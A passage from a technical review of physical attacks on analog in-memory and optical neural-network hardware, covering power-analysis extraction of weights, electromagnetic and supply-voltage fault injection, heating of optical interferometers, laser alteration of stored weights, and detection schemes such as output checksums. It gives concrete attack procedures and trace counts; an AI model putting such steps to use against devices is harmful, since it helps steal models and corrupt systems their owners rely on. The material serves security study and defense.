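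This limit is exact only for an ideal array. With wire resistance, the total depends slightly on where each conductance sits, but an attacker would need very precise measurements and a good model of the wires to exploit this. Even on their own, the row totals show which inputs have the largest weights, which can help an attacker design misleading inputs.

To separate the cells in a row, the attacker needs a signal that differs from column to column. The ADCs provide one, because each conversion measures the current from one column or one pair of columns. A sufficiently fine localized probe can also help. The Michigan team cites electromagnetic probes with sub-millimetre resolution, which is enough to separate neighbouring tiles half a millimetre wide but not the columns inside them.

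Another approach is profiling, in which the attacker loads known weights into an identical chip, records its power, and trains a statistical model to recognize the patterns that different weights produce. No amount of training can distinguish two sets of weights that produce identical power for every input, so in practice profiling has to rely on differences that come from the converters, the timing or the imperfections of the array.

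### How correlation power analysis works

Correlation power analysis is a standard way to find a secret number from many noisy traces. Cryptographers use it to recover encryption keys a piece at a time. Applied to a weight, it works like this:

1. Choose a value that the chip calculates from a known input and one unknown weight, such as their product.
2. Run the chip on many known inputs and record a power trace for each.
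3. List the possible weights. For each one, work out the value that the chip would have calculated from each input, and predict how much power this would take.
4. Compare each list of predictions with the measured power, using the correlation coefficient $\rho$. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.
5. Keep the weight with the highest correlation, and use it in the calculations for the next weight.

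The third step needs a leakage model, a rule that links a calculated value to power consumption. For digital chips, the rule is usually based on the number of 1s in a binary number (its Hamming weight) or the number of bits that flip when one number replaces another (the Hamming distance).

Suppose a digital chip multiplies the inputs 1, 3 and 5 by a weight that is either 3 or 5. A weight of 3 gives 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four 1s in binary. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three 1s. If the measured power is 2.1, 3.9 and 3.2 in some unit, its correlation with the counts of 1s is 0.13 for a weight of 3 and 0.99 for a weight of 5, so the attacker chooses 5.

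Real correlations are much lower, because noise and other activity on the chip also affect the power. A common estimate of the number of traces needed is

$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{\rho^2}$$

where $z$ sets how confident the attacker wants to be. With $z = 5$, a correlation of 0.2 requires about 625 traces and a correlation of 0.1 requires 2,500.

This method has trouble with analog arithmetic because correlation ignores scale. If the current through a cell is the weight times the input, a weight of 10 predicts currents of 10, 30 and 50 for inputs of 1, 3 and 5, and a weight of 20 predicts 20, 60 and 100. The second list is twice the first, so both weights fit the measurements equally well, as does every other positive weight. The attacker can get around this by testing several weights together, since their ratios affect the pattern, or by using a part of the circuit that does not respond in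 proportion. An attacker who has calibrated their equipment and can measure a single column's current can solve the column equation directly, without using correlation.

### Simulated recovery from analog columns

Sapui adapts correlation power analysis to analog columns in the third chapter of his dissertation. In the main circuit, the current from 16 active rows charges a column wire and then enters an analog circuit that calculates tanh, a function that flattens large positive and negative values. Both the charging energy and the tanh circuit's response are nonlinear. For each hypothesis about the weights, Sapui predicts the charging energy and the tanh circuit's activity, then correlates each prediction with the corresponding part of the power trace.

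The simulations include variation between cells, measurement noise, and the wiring and capacitors that smooth the supply current. For resistive memory, the correlation during charging ranged from 0.21 to 0.27, depending on the amount of smoothing, which corresponds to an estimated 343 to 567 traces. Magnetic memory (MRAM) leaked slightly less, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.23 and an estimated 473 to 772 traces. The tanh stage gave lower correlations for both memory types. Sorrentino and colleagues also list a 2024 conference paper on how vulnerable MRAM arrays are to model extraction.

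Sapui used the formula above to calculate these trace counts from the correlations, rather than running attacks until they succeeded. In a separate simulation of the ADC's effect, the attack succeeded after 1,000 traces every time with a 6-bit ADC, 97% of the time with an 8-bit one and 90% with a 10-bit one. Adding a little random noise at the input of the 8-bit ADC reduced the success rate to 81%.

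It is harder to tell how much of a network such an attack would recover. Sixteen rows of four-bit weights allow $16^{16}$ combinations per column, about 18 billion billion, which is too many to test. The chapter gives no procedure for narrowing them down and reports no full table of recovered weights. The chapter also describes the tanh stage as less visible with more smoothing, but the reported correlations for that stage rise with more smoothing, from 0.14 to 0.18 for resistive memory. It is therefore unclear how the capacitors on a real circuit board would affect the attack.

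The same chapter gives much lower trace counts, from 47 for phase-change memory to 322 for SRAM. Those counts are for bytes of an encryption key, which have only 256 possible values each, and are of little use for estimating how many traces it takes to recover network weights.

Sapui also simulated a network with three such layers in resistive memory. The correlation fell from 0.22 in the first layer to 0.17 in the second and 0.12 in the third, and the estimated number of traces needed rose from 517 to 866 and then 1,737. He attributes the decline to tanh, which compresses the signals as they pass through the network, and to the shared supply, which mixes the layers' currents. For networks like this, he recommends profiling. The attacker cuts each trace into sections by layer, learns from a known chip how each section varies with the weights, and picks the most likely weights for the victim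 chip.

The chapter's most concrete recovery involves a different type of classifier, based on hyperdimensional computing, which represents each category as a very long string of bits and assigns an input to the category whose string differs from it least. In the simulated memory, a row discharges faster when more of its bits differ from the input, so a close match uses less power. The attack tries the possible values of one byte, keeps those that the classifier assigns to the target category, and picks the one that uses the least power. With 338 candidates, it recovered 28 of the first 32 bytes of a stored string. Combining the classifier's ordinary answers with power measurements, as this attack does, can make extraction easier.

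### Reading the converters

The ADC is an attractive target because attacking it avoids the row-total limit. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues describe an attack in which only one row of a tile is active at a time, so the current in each column depends on a single weight. The columns share an ADC that reads them one at a time, so an attacker who can infer the ADC's output from its power use learns the weights in that row one by one.

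They studied an oscillator-based ADC like the one in the IBM design. A larger input produces more pulses, and the extra switching uses more power. On their substitute hardware, they recorded 100 power traces for each of the 256 possible outputs and trained several neural networks to work out the output from a trace. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, was 93% accurate on new traces, compared with 84% for the next best network. It also kept most of its accuracy when they changed the supply voltage and clock speed without retraining it.

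The paper does not define accuracy precisely, so 93% could be the share of correct bits or of correct eight-bit outputs. The transformer predicts each bit separately. If 93% is the share of correct bits and errors are independent, it would get all eight right only about 56% of the time. In either case, repeating the measurement would correct random errors, because the weights stay the same.

A more serious difficulty is that the signal from a single weight may be too small for the ADC to measure well. If an 8-bit ADC serves a column of 256 cells and its range covers all of them at full strength, one fully conducting cell changes the output by about one step, so the attacker cannot distinguish 16 conductance levels in that cell. Designers usually choose a narrower range because all the rows are rarely at full strength together, but one weight would still use only a small part of it. Instead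 of measuring weights one at a time, the attacker could drive many rows in different combinations and solve the resulting equations for the weights. That should work in principle, but Siyadatzadeh and colleagues tested neither approach on an array.

*Analog CiM Security Analysis* (Goudzwaard, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, goes further and recovers every weight in a very small array. The array has 32 rows and four columns of resistive memory, oscillator-based ADCs, and weights that can take only three values. The attack first estimates how the three values are distributed within each row. It then compares the crossbar's power consumption under different input patterns to find the position and value of each weight. The thesis is under embargo until 10 December 2026, and its abstract does not state whether Goudzwaard simulated the crossbar or built it. Weights with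 only three possible values are also much easier to recover than weights with 16 or 256.

Attacks do not transfer easily between analog and digital in-memory computing, and a digital example shows why. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) simulated an attack on a digital SRAM array with four-bit weights. The attack activated one weight at a time and sorted the weights by how many 1s each contained in binary. Because 7, 11, 13 and 14 all contain three 1s, the attack added a known weight of 1 to each. The sums are 8, 12, 14 and 15, which contain one, two, three and four 1s, so the attack could distinguish them by their power use.

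This method recovered every weight in a noise-free simulation. It relies on carries in binary addition, which have no equivalent in an analog column, where adding a known weight just increases the current by a fixed amount. But an analog current already shows the size of a weight, so an attacker who can isolate that current does not need the method.

### Reading weights from emitted light

A switching transistor gives off extremely faint light, mostly in the near infrared. Silicon is transparent to part of this light, so a sensitive camera can observe it through the back of an opened chip. Photon-emission analysis uses this light to find which parts of a circuit are active. Unlike a measurement at the supply pins, the camera image shows where the activity is, so it can separate columns that switch at the same time.

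Read and colleagues (2022) used the technique to steal weights held in non-volatile memory cells, with 99% accuracy according to Mir and colleagues, who call the method semi-invasive. This term normally means the attacker opens the package but makes no electrical contact with the circuit inside. Mir and colleagues' summary omits the number of cells and the measurement conditions, so the 99% is hard to compare with the ADC results.

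Measuring the chip's light emission suits an attacker with a laboratory and a few chips to spare. The attacker needs to succeed only once if every unit contains the same model. Attackers can also infer weights by aiming a laser at the chip, plant a hidden circuit during manufacture to help with extraction, or sense the supply voltage remotely.

### Why full extraction is harder than it looks

Most of these attacks recover a few weights, a single layer or a tiny array. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to recover a whole trained network, one weight at a time. They simulated digital chips that calculate with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of significant digits and a separate exponent.

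One study assumes an unusually strong attacker, who knows the architecture and sees the exact, noise-free Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running total inside the network. Under the same conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover a key for AES, a widely used cipher. But 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly in a small image-recognition network with eight layers.

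A copy that worked as well as the original was far easier to get. With the Hamming-distance model, these were the results for three networks:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image-recognition network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, which suggests that depth causes most of the difference between them. The number of traces also rises with depth within VGG-11, from 500 for the second layer to 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number grows exponentially with depth.

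With 200,000 traces, the attack on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer. The calculations took about 2,400 hours on a graphics processor, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. If the requirements kept growing at the rate seen between the first two networks, ResNet-18 would need roughly two million traces and $50,000. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but it suggests that cost alone would not stop a well-funded attacker with perfect measurements.

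Noise is the bigger obstacle. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from an earlier physical attack on a graphics processor. At that level, their attack with 12.24 million traces exactly recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.74% of the second-layer weights of another trained network.

Correlation power analysis is harder on neural networks than on ciphers, partly because it needs varied data to tell one weight from another. A cipher spreads a small change in its input through everything that follows, while a trained classifier gradually discards differences that don't matter to its answer, so its deep layers see less varied data. In tests, real images worked much better than random inputs because the network had learned to keep the differences between them.

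The other reason is rounding. The chip adds up products one at a time, and the running total tends to grow. When the chip adds a small product to a large total, it loses the product's last digits. Two neighbouring values of the weight can then give the same total, which Qaiss and colleagues call a collision. Even a perfect measurement of that total cannot distinguish the two values. Towards the end of a long sum, nearly all the totals for neighbouring weights collide.

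Rounding also explains why approximate copies work so well. An error too small to affect the total in the attack is usually too small to affect it when the copy runs. Other steps, such as turning all negative numbers into zero, also remove errors. The 5,000-trace copy of the small network was as accurate as the original, and as useful as an exact replica for designing adversarial inputs. After a partial extraction, Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took much less data than training from scratch.

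### Which obstacles apply to analog arrays

Qaiss and colleagues studied only digital floating-point arithmetic, so what their results mean for analog arrays is a matter of reasoning, not measurement.

The drop in data variety should carry over, because it comes from what the network has learned. If two rows always receive voltages in the same proportion, an attacker cannot work out how much of the column current comes from each. An attacker also learns nothing about the weights on a row that stays at zero, but those weights don't affect the network's answers, so a working copy doesn't need them. The decline in Sapui's three-layer simulation is consistent with this but only weakly supports it, because he attributes the decline to tanh and the shared supply.

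Errors may accumulate less than in the digital attack, where the attacker works out the inputs to each layer from the weights already recovered, so early mistakes affect later layers. In an analog chip, the ADC outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next after some digital processing. An attacker who can read the ADCs in every layer could work out those inputs from measurements, without relying on the recovered weights. They still couldn't freely choose the inputs to deeper layers, so they couldn't activate one row at a time there.

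Floating-point collisions do not occur in an analog column, because the column adds all its currents at once and the ADC rounds only the final sum. That rounding can hide a small weight, as in the example of a cell that changes the output by one step. But for some combinations of the other inputs, the small weight will change the rounded output. Enough different inputs should therefore reveal it, provided that the deeper layers still receive varied data.

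In the digital attack, the attacker recovers one weight at a time by observing the running total after every product. An analog column adds all its products at once, so it has no running total to observe. In layers after the first, the attacker has to find all the weights in a column together, and a column can have hundreds. This means solving a set of linear equations, which is a well-understood problem but requires accurate readings from each column, and total power cannot provide them.

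Weights on an analog chip have few possible values, which helps an attacker because fewer, more widely spaced values are easier to tell apart in noisy measurements. Qaiss and colleagues searched 16-bit numbers between about −5 and 5, roughly 35,000 values. A four-bit cell has 16 levels, and Goudzwaard's weights have three values. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that networks with integer weights may be easier to attack, but leave the question to future work.

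It is unclear how much noise would hinder extraction from a real analog chip. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured input data leaking from a fabricated array but did not try to recover weights, so their measurements do not establish whether an attacker would need thousands of traces or many millions.

Exact recovery also makes less sense as a goal for analog hardware. Because of programming error, even a perfect measurement of a chip would give an attacker a slightly inaccurate copy of the trained model. The copy should still work, since the chip itself works with the same inaccuracies. An attacker who needs the exact trained weights would do better to look for the digital master copy used to program the chip.

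## Interference with signals during computation

An attacker who only wants wrong answers does not have to learn the weights or change them. Transient interference disturbs a chip's voltages, currents or light while it computes. The results are wrong for as long as the disturbance lasts, but the stored weights survive and the next undisturbed computation is correct. Anyone who inspects the weights afterwards will find nothing amiss. (Some disturbances do more lasting damage: Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, simulate a laser attack that also alters weights.)

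An attacker can disturb the signals with an electromagnetic field, a change in the supply voltage, or heat. An attacker who only wants to spoil results doesn't need precise timing. The charge-domain array that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured takes 5 nanoseconds per step, so a disturbance lasting a millisecond would cover 200,000 steps.

### Why a few millivolts matter

A logic gate only has to distinguish two voltage levels. With a 0.9 V supply, it switches at roughly 0.45 V, so if a wire that should be at 0 V picks up 0.05 V of interference, the next gate still reads a 0 and passes on a clean signal.

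An ADC has to distinguish many levels. If an 8-bit ADC covers the range from 0 to 0.9 V, each of its steps is

$$\frac{0.9\ \text{V}}{2^8} \approx 3.5\ \text{mV}$$

wide, and the same 50 millivolts moves its output by about 14 steps. The digital circuits that follow cannot tell that anything went wrong, because every number from 0 to 255 is a legitimate result.

Many analog signals are smaller than this. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* (2022) notes that sensor signals are often only a few millivolts, so disturbing them takes less power than disturbing digital signals of a volt or more. In *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning* (2025), Wei, Wan and colleagues measured a fabricated chip that typically reads its resistive cells at about 0.1 V. If its 4-bit ADCs divided that range evenly into 16 levels, each level would be about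 6 millivolts wide.

How much error a network can tolerate depends on its task. Wei and colleagues measured the noise on the chip and simulated its effect on several networks, with one set of ADC reference voltages for each group of eight ADCs. An image classifier's accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.7%, but the average distance a simulated drone flew before hitting something fell from 899 metres to less than 20. Tuning the references separately for each ADC raised the distance to 691 metres. The drone is more fragile because each decision affects its next input, so errors build up. The study involved no attacker, but reference voltages are analog signals too, and an attacker who could shift them might do similar harm.

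The timing of a disturbance also matters. In an array that processes its inputs one bit at a time, an error of five steps adds 640 to the result if it occurs during the top bit of an 8-bit input, but only 5 if it occurs during the lowest.

Some designs have partial protection. Where an array subtracts paired columns to handle negative weights, a disturbance that shifts both columns equally cancels out.

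### Electromagnetic fields

Any wire also acts as an antenna, though usually a poor one. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) explains how an attacker can use this to change the output of an ADC. A wire picks up some frequencies much better than others, and the shorter the wire, the higher those frequencies are. For short wires they are in the gigahertz range, far above the signals that most ADCs are meant to measure. A perfectly linear circuit would average such a fast wave to zero.

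Real amplifiers are slightly nonlinear. Suppose the output contains a small squared term, so that $v_{\text{out}} = a_1 v_{\text{in}} + a_2 v_{\text{in}}^2$. For an incoming wave $v_{\text{in}} = \hat v \sin \omega t$, the squared term is

$$a_2 \hat v^2 \sin^2 \omega t = \frac{a_2 \hat v^2}{2} - \frac{a_2 \hat v^2}{2}\cos 2\omega t$$

The second part averages to zero, but the first is a steady offset that the ADC measures as if it were a real signal. An attacker can make the offset rise and fall by slowly varying the strength of the wave. Diodes that protect the chip's inputs from static electricity have a similar effect. Sampling also helps the attacker, because an ADC that takes a million samples a second gives the same readings for a wave at 100.001 megahertz as for one at 1 kilohertz.

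Giechaskiel and colleagues tested six commercial ADCs from four manufacturers, with resolutions from 8 to 24 bits. All six turned high-frequency waves into false readings, but three did so cleanly only when the researchers tuned the frequency carefully, in one case in steps of 100 hertz. The researchers also modulated a recording of "OK Google, turn on the flashlight" onto each of 26 carrier frequencies and fed it into a smartphone's headphone socket. The phone recognized "OK Google" every time and carried out the full command at 23 of the frequencies.

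In these main tests, the signal arrived by wire. A remote attacker must first get enough power into the circuit, which takes four times as much transmitted power each time the distance doubles. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) likewise identifies frequency and power as the main conditions for success, and reports that attacks work best at a resonant frequency of the target.

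No one seems to have published an electromagnetic or supply-voltage attack on a fabricated analog AI array. Research on sensors and ADCs makes such an attack plausible, but arrays will probably respond differently. The array that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured is less than 0.3 millimetres across, and wires that short resonate only above 100 gigahertz. A distant attacker would be more likely to succeed by targeting the longer wires that carry power or connect a sensor to the board. The sensor connection is a particularly good target because encryption doesn't protect it and, as *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out, the analog part of the link can't be authenticated. Attacking this connection works equally well whether the network runs on an analog or a digital chip.

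An attacker who has the device can instead hold a coil close to the chip and send a strong pulse through the coil. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) applies this method to neural networks on digital embedded hardware and reports that it can work through the packaging. The probe tip in those experiments was 4 millimetres wide. Over a small analog array, a tip that size would also cover much of the surrounding digital circuitry, so it might be hard to tell whether the array or the digital circuitry had produced the wrong answer.

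Causing a wrong answer is easier than causing a specific one. Giechaskiel and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can only disrupt a reading, those who can inject one particular waveform, and those who can inject any waveform. If a field raises all ten outputs of a digit classifier by the same amount, the same output remains the highest and the answer does not change. To turn a 5 into a 7, the attacker needs to affect the output columns by different amounts, or disturb an earlier layer in a way that has this result.

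### Changes in the supply voltage

Voltage glitching briefly disturbs a device's power supply. On a digital processor, it can corrupt data or make the processor skip an instruction, and *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) mentions its use against cryptographic systems. On an analog chip, the supply often also sets the size of the signals.

In the earlier example, three capacitors hold +1 and one holds −1. With a 0.9 V supply, their shared wire settles at 0.675 V. If the supply drops by 10%, to 0.81 V, the wire settles at about 0.61 V, which is 19 steps lower on an 8-bit ADC with a fixed range. But if the ADC takes its range from the same supply, that range also shrinks by 10% and the reading is still correct. A glitch could still cause an error in that case if it starts after the capacitors have charged and before the ADC reads the wire.

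Good design can make an array largely insensitive to slow changes in supply voltage and temperature. In *PICO-RAM*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) measured a fabricated charge-domain array that works at supply voltages from 0.65 to 1.2 V and temperatures from −40 to 105 °C. The array uses capacitors for every step of its analog calculation and transistors only as switches. In tests on two image collections, the largest accuracy loss they report is 1.3%, at a supply of 0.8 V. The array's random noise averages 0.4 of an ADC step.

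These figures are the best evidence that analog arrays need not be fragile, but they were measured under steady conditions. The clock slowed from 22 megahertz at 1.2 V to 2 megahertz at 0.65 V. An attacker who suddenly lowers the voltage leaves the clock at full speed, so some circuits might not finish in time. The chip may also be unusual. Chen and colleagues compare it with seven other analog designs and could list a temperature range for only two of them.

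### Simulated supply faults in spiking networks

*Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (Nagarajan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how power supply faults affect analog neurons, based entirely on simulation. The researchers began by changing the supply voltage of two common neuron circuits by up to 20% in either direction. These circuits normally run on 1 V and fire when the accumulated voltage reaches 0.5 V.

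Changing the supply voltage changed both the amplitude of the spikes that reach a neuron and the neuron's firing threshold. The amplitude fell from 200 to 136 nanoamperes when the supply dropped to 0.8 V and rose to 264 nanoamperes at 1.2 V. The threshold fell by about 18% at 0.8 V and rose by about 17% at 1.2 V. Weaker spikes make a neuron fire later, while a lower threshold makes it fire sooner. The weaker spikes alone delayed firing by 53.7% in one of the two circuits and by 14.5% in the other.

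The researchers then made similar changes in a software model of a spiking network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 100 excitatory neurons, which receive the image, and 100 inhibitory neurons. Each excitatory neuron activates one inhibitory neuron, which then suppresses all the other excitatory ones. Without an attack the network was 75.92% accurate. These were the worst results for each part of the system:

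| Part disturbed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Circuits that supply the input spikes | 1.5% |
| Thresholds of excitatory neurons | 7.32% |
| Thresholds of inhibitory neurons | 84.52% |
| Thresholds of both groups | 85.65% |
| Whole system, through the shared supply | 84.93% |

The losses must be relative to the original accuracy, since a network that starts at 75.92% cannot lose 85 percentage points. A relative loss of 85.65% leaves it about 11% accurate, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

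To disturb only one part of the network, an attacker must know the chip's layout and have something like a focused laser. Disturbing the whole system requires only control of the power supply and is nearly as damaging.

Lower thresholds caused most of the harm, especially in the inhibitory neurons. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the inhibitory layer being the last before the output, so nothing can correct its errors. Their description of the wiring suggests another reason, which is that inhibitory neurons that fire too easily may silence most of the network.

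The result for the whole system is harder to explain. A lower supply voltage weakens the spikes and lowers the threshold. In a neuron that adds up its inputs, these changes should partly cancel out, yet accuracy fell almost as far as when only the thresholds changed. In the network model, the effect of each spike also varied by no more than 20%, although the circuit simulation had shown a change of 32%.

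The faults were apparently present while the network was learning, since Nagarajan and colleagues describe the disturbed quantities as training parameters and report accuracy for a network that trained on only 1,000 images. If so, the damage would remain in the learned weights after the supply recovered. A chip that is loaded with trained weights and glitched during use might do better or worse than these figures.

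Most of the paper's remedies make the sensitive voltages independent of the supply. A bandgap reference, a standard circuit whose output barely depends on supply or temperature, kept the threshold within 0.56% for supplies between 0.85 and 1 V and almost eliminated the loss. It increased the area of the 200-neuron design by 65%, though a larger chip could share one reference among many neurons. Enlarging one transistor in each neuron reduced the loss at 0.8 V to 3.49% and raised power use by 25%.

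Nagarajan and colleagues also propose adding a dummy neuron to each layer. It receives a constant stream of spikes, and a change of 10% or more in its firing count signals an attack. This adds only about 1% to power and area. They say the defense works only against local disturbances. Because they count spikes over 100 milliseconds, a glitch of a few microseconds would also barely affect the count.

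### Heat in an optical chip

Heat acts more slowly than a glitch. Its effect on memory cells depends greatly on the design, as the earlier figures for phase-change cells and the measurements by Chen and colleagues show. In Semiconductor Engineering's article *How Secure Are Analog Circuits?*, an engineer at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS mentions heating as a possible way to begin an attack on analog circuits. The article also describes how little research exists on the subject.

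Optical networks are an obvious target because heat changes the phases that represent their weights. If an interferometer has a phase difference $\varphi$ and heat adds an error $\delta$, the shares of the light that leave through its two exits are

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\varphi+\delta}{2}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\varphi+\delta}{2}\right)$$

With $\varphi = 0$, an error of $\pi/2$ sends half of the light to the second exit, and an error of $\pi$ sends all of it there. Small errors matter most when the light is evenly split. At $\varphi = \pi/2$, an error of 0.1 radians reduces the first exit's share from 50% to 45%, while at $\varphi = 0$ the same error reduces it from 100% to 99.75%.

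Warming a 100-micrometre stretch of silicon waveguide by roughly 40 °C produces a phase error of $\pi$ at the usual infrared wavelength of 1,550 nanometres. Light from one interferometer passes through others in the mesh, so an error at one point can change many entries of the matrix.

In *SecONN*, Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a real silicon chip. The chip was an optical switch and contained no neural network. It takes in two beams of equal power, delays one and combines them, much like the second half of an interferometer. Normally the voltage on a diode controls the delay, which determines which exit the light takes. The chip also has a small heater for fine adjustment, and heating that one point was enough to reverse the switch completely.

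The researchers used the chip's own heater, so the measurement directly represents an attacker who can control that heater. Nishida and colleagues argue that a laser aimed at the waveguide would do the same without an electrical connection, which is plausible, but they did not test it. (Heat might also come from another user's software running on the same chip, or from a hardware Trojan, a threat to optical networks that *SafeLight* examines.)

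The paper studies the consequences for a neural network only in simulation. The network recognises handwritten digits with three layers of weights. Its optical hardware multiplies by one 16-by-16 matrix at a time and needs 945 such multiplications per image. An error of $\pi$ in one randomly chosen phase reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 93.8% on average, but in the worst case accuracy fell to 2.5%, well below the 10% or so expected from guessing. An attacker who heats a random spot will therefore usually achieve little, and the paper does not describe how to find the most damaging spot on a real chip.

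### Detecting the heat with a checksum

A temperature sensor beside the array can detect that the whole chip is warming up, but it may miss heat concentrated on one waveguide. Nishida and colleagues instead check the network's answers. During training, they teach the network to keep the sum of its first five outputs close to the sum of its last five. The checksum is the difference between the two sums:

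$$C = (y_1 + \dots + y_5) - (y_6 + \dots + y_{10})$$

The monitored value stays near zero in normal operation, and the system reports an attack if it exceeds a threshold. An ordinary digital processor can calculate this value, so the optical circuits need no extra parts. The additional training goal did not reduce accuracy, which was 97.7% without it.

The checksum misses any error that leaves the balance unchanged. If the outputs are in numerical order, those for 5 and 7 are both in the second half, so a fault that moves light from one to the other does not affect $C$. To catch more of these errors, the scheme also sends light of two additional wavelengths through the same mesh. The phases depend on wavelength, so the mesh performs a slightly different multiplication at each one. Each wavelength has its own checksum, and an error that leaves one checksum unchanged may change another.

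The simulations covered phase errors of three sizes at every phase shifter, with 10,000 test images. With three wavelengths, the detector caught an average of 88.7% of the images that the network got wrong because of the attack. With one wavelength it caught 86.6%, so the extra wavelengths contributed little. Its lowest recall was 60.3%, and an attacker who knew about the detector would look for the places where it performs worst.

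The paper sets the threshold to allow a 5% error rate without attacks. It calls these errors false negatives, but they must be false alarms, because there is no attack to miss. That rate is high for a device that runs continuously. A camera that classifies 30 images a second would raise 90 false alarms a minute. Its owner could wait for several alarms in quick succession before reacting, which would still catch prolonged heating but might miss an attack on a single image.

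The checksum's main advantage over direct testing is speed. Direct testing sends known signals through the mesh before each image and checks the results. For the 16-by-16 mesh, this adds 16 multiplications to the 945 needed for the image, or 1.7% more time. For a 64-by-64 mesh, it adds 64 multiplications to only 65, which nearly doubles the time. Direct testing would also miss heat applied after the test, whereas the checksum covers the computation itself. In January 2026, the same group's *PrometheusFree* (Nishida, Midoh and colleagues, 2026) presented another detection method, for laser attacks.

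## Attacks that change the stored weights

Changing the stored weights causes a persistent fault, an error that outlasts the attack and affects every later computation until something rewrites the damaged cell. Sapui, who attacked a magnetic memory chip, counted an error as persistent only if it read back identically 100 times in a row, survived at least five power cycles and disappeared after a clean rewrite.

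These errors are worse in non-volatile memory, such as flash, phase-change, resistive and magnetic cells, because they persist through a restart. Restarting an SRAM array repairs the damage because the array reloads its weights from storage.

The device doesn't have to be on during the attack. *Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks* (Grandamme, Tissot and colleagues, 2024) describes using a laser to permanently change individual bits in the flash memory of an unpowered microcontroller. The beam heats the cells, which lets trapped charge escape. The attacker doesn't have to time the shots, and any sensors on the chip that might detect the laser are off too.

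### A flipped bit and a shifted conductance

A digital weight changes in discrete steps, and the size of the step depends on which bit flips. The number 3, stored as a signed 8-bit weight, is 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit changes it to 2, and flipping the highest changes it to −125.

Attackers can target individual bits quite precisely. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* reports a 2021 experiment on a microcontroller's flash memory with a laser spot 15 micrometres wide. Moving the spot sideways hit each of the 32 bits in a word. The laser could turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. Grandamme and colleagues explain that laser attacks during a read corrupt the value as it leaves the memory but don't change the stored value. These attacks can still do harm if they happen while a processor is loading a model. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors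 via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes earlier work that changed several weights this way and made a network misclassify its inputs.

A conductance can shift by any amount. If the 50-microsiemens cell in the earlier two-by-two crossbar drops to 45, the first column carries 11 microamperes instead of 12. This error is milder than a bit flip that turns 3 into −125, but it is also harder to notice. Digital memories can store extra check bits that reveal a flipped bit. In the analog cell, 45 microsiemens is a valid value, and the owner never expected exactly 50 because of programming error.

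The harm also depends on how the array splits each weight across cells. *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a design that stores each 8-bit weight in four cells of two bits each. The cell with the top two bits counts 64 times as much as the cell with the bottom two, so the same shift can be serious in one cell and negligible in another.

Grandamme and colleagues attacked digital flash memory. Its read circuit compares each cell's current with a reference, so a cell that loses only a little charge still reads correctly. An analog flash array computes with the current itself, so even a small loss of charge would alter the weight. An attacker would therefore probably need less heat to damage an analog array than a digital one. But the laser spot in the experiment was larger than a cell and heated several at once, so changing just one weight would be harder in an analog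 array.

### A simulated laser attack on a crossbar

Rahman and Burleson simulated a crossbar of 256 by 128 memristors, each with its own transistor. Light that strikes silicon near a cell frees electric charge, which produces a brief photocurrent. The researchers used this current first to measure weights and then to change them. Their attacker can observe the column currents but cannot control the inputs.

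To measure weights, they injected 10 to 40 microamperes into individual cells with resistances from 5 to 20 kilohms and recorded how much the column's output changed. They then fitted a formula for the resistance in kilohms:

$$R_{\text{est}} = 1.501 \times |\text{slope}| - 1.47$$

The formula works if "slope" means injected current per unit of change in output current. For a 10-kilohm cell, raising the injected current from 10 to 40 microamperes increased the output change from 1.28 to 5.21. The slope is therefore 30 / 3.93, or about 7.63, and the formula gives 9.98 kilohms. Inverting the ratio would make the estimate negative.

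The paper's data show that cells with higher resistance cause smaller changes in output, although its text says the opposite. An injection of 40 microamperes changed the output by 9.25 microamperes at 5 kilohms and by 2.78 microamperes at 20 kilohms. These figures fit a current divider, in which the photocurrent splits between the memristor and another path with a resistance of about 1.5 kilohms. Less of the current flows through the memristor when its resistance is higher.

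The abstract's claim of up to 99.7% accuracy is based on a single 10-kilohm test case, which was easy because 10 kilohms was one of the five resistances used to fit the formula. A test on a 17-kilohm cell is better evidence because that resistance was not used in the fit. The error was 2.35% with two injected currents and 0.35% with more.

The formula also requires the injected current. The simulation sets this current exactly, but a real attacker would have to estimate it from the laser's power. Overestimating it by 10% would make a 10-kilohm cell appear to have a resistance of 11.1 kilohms.

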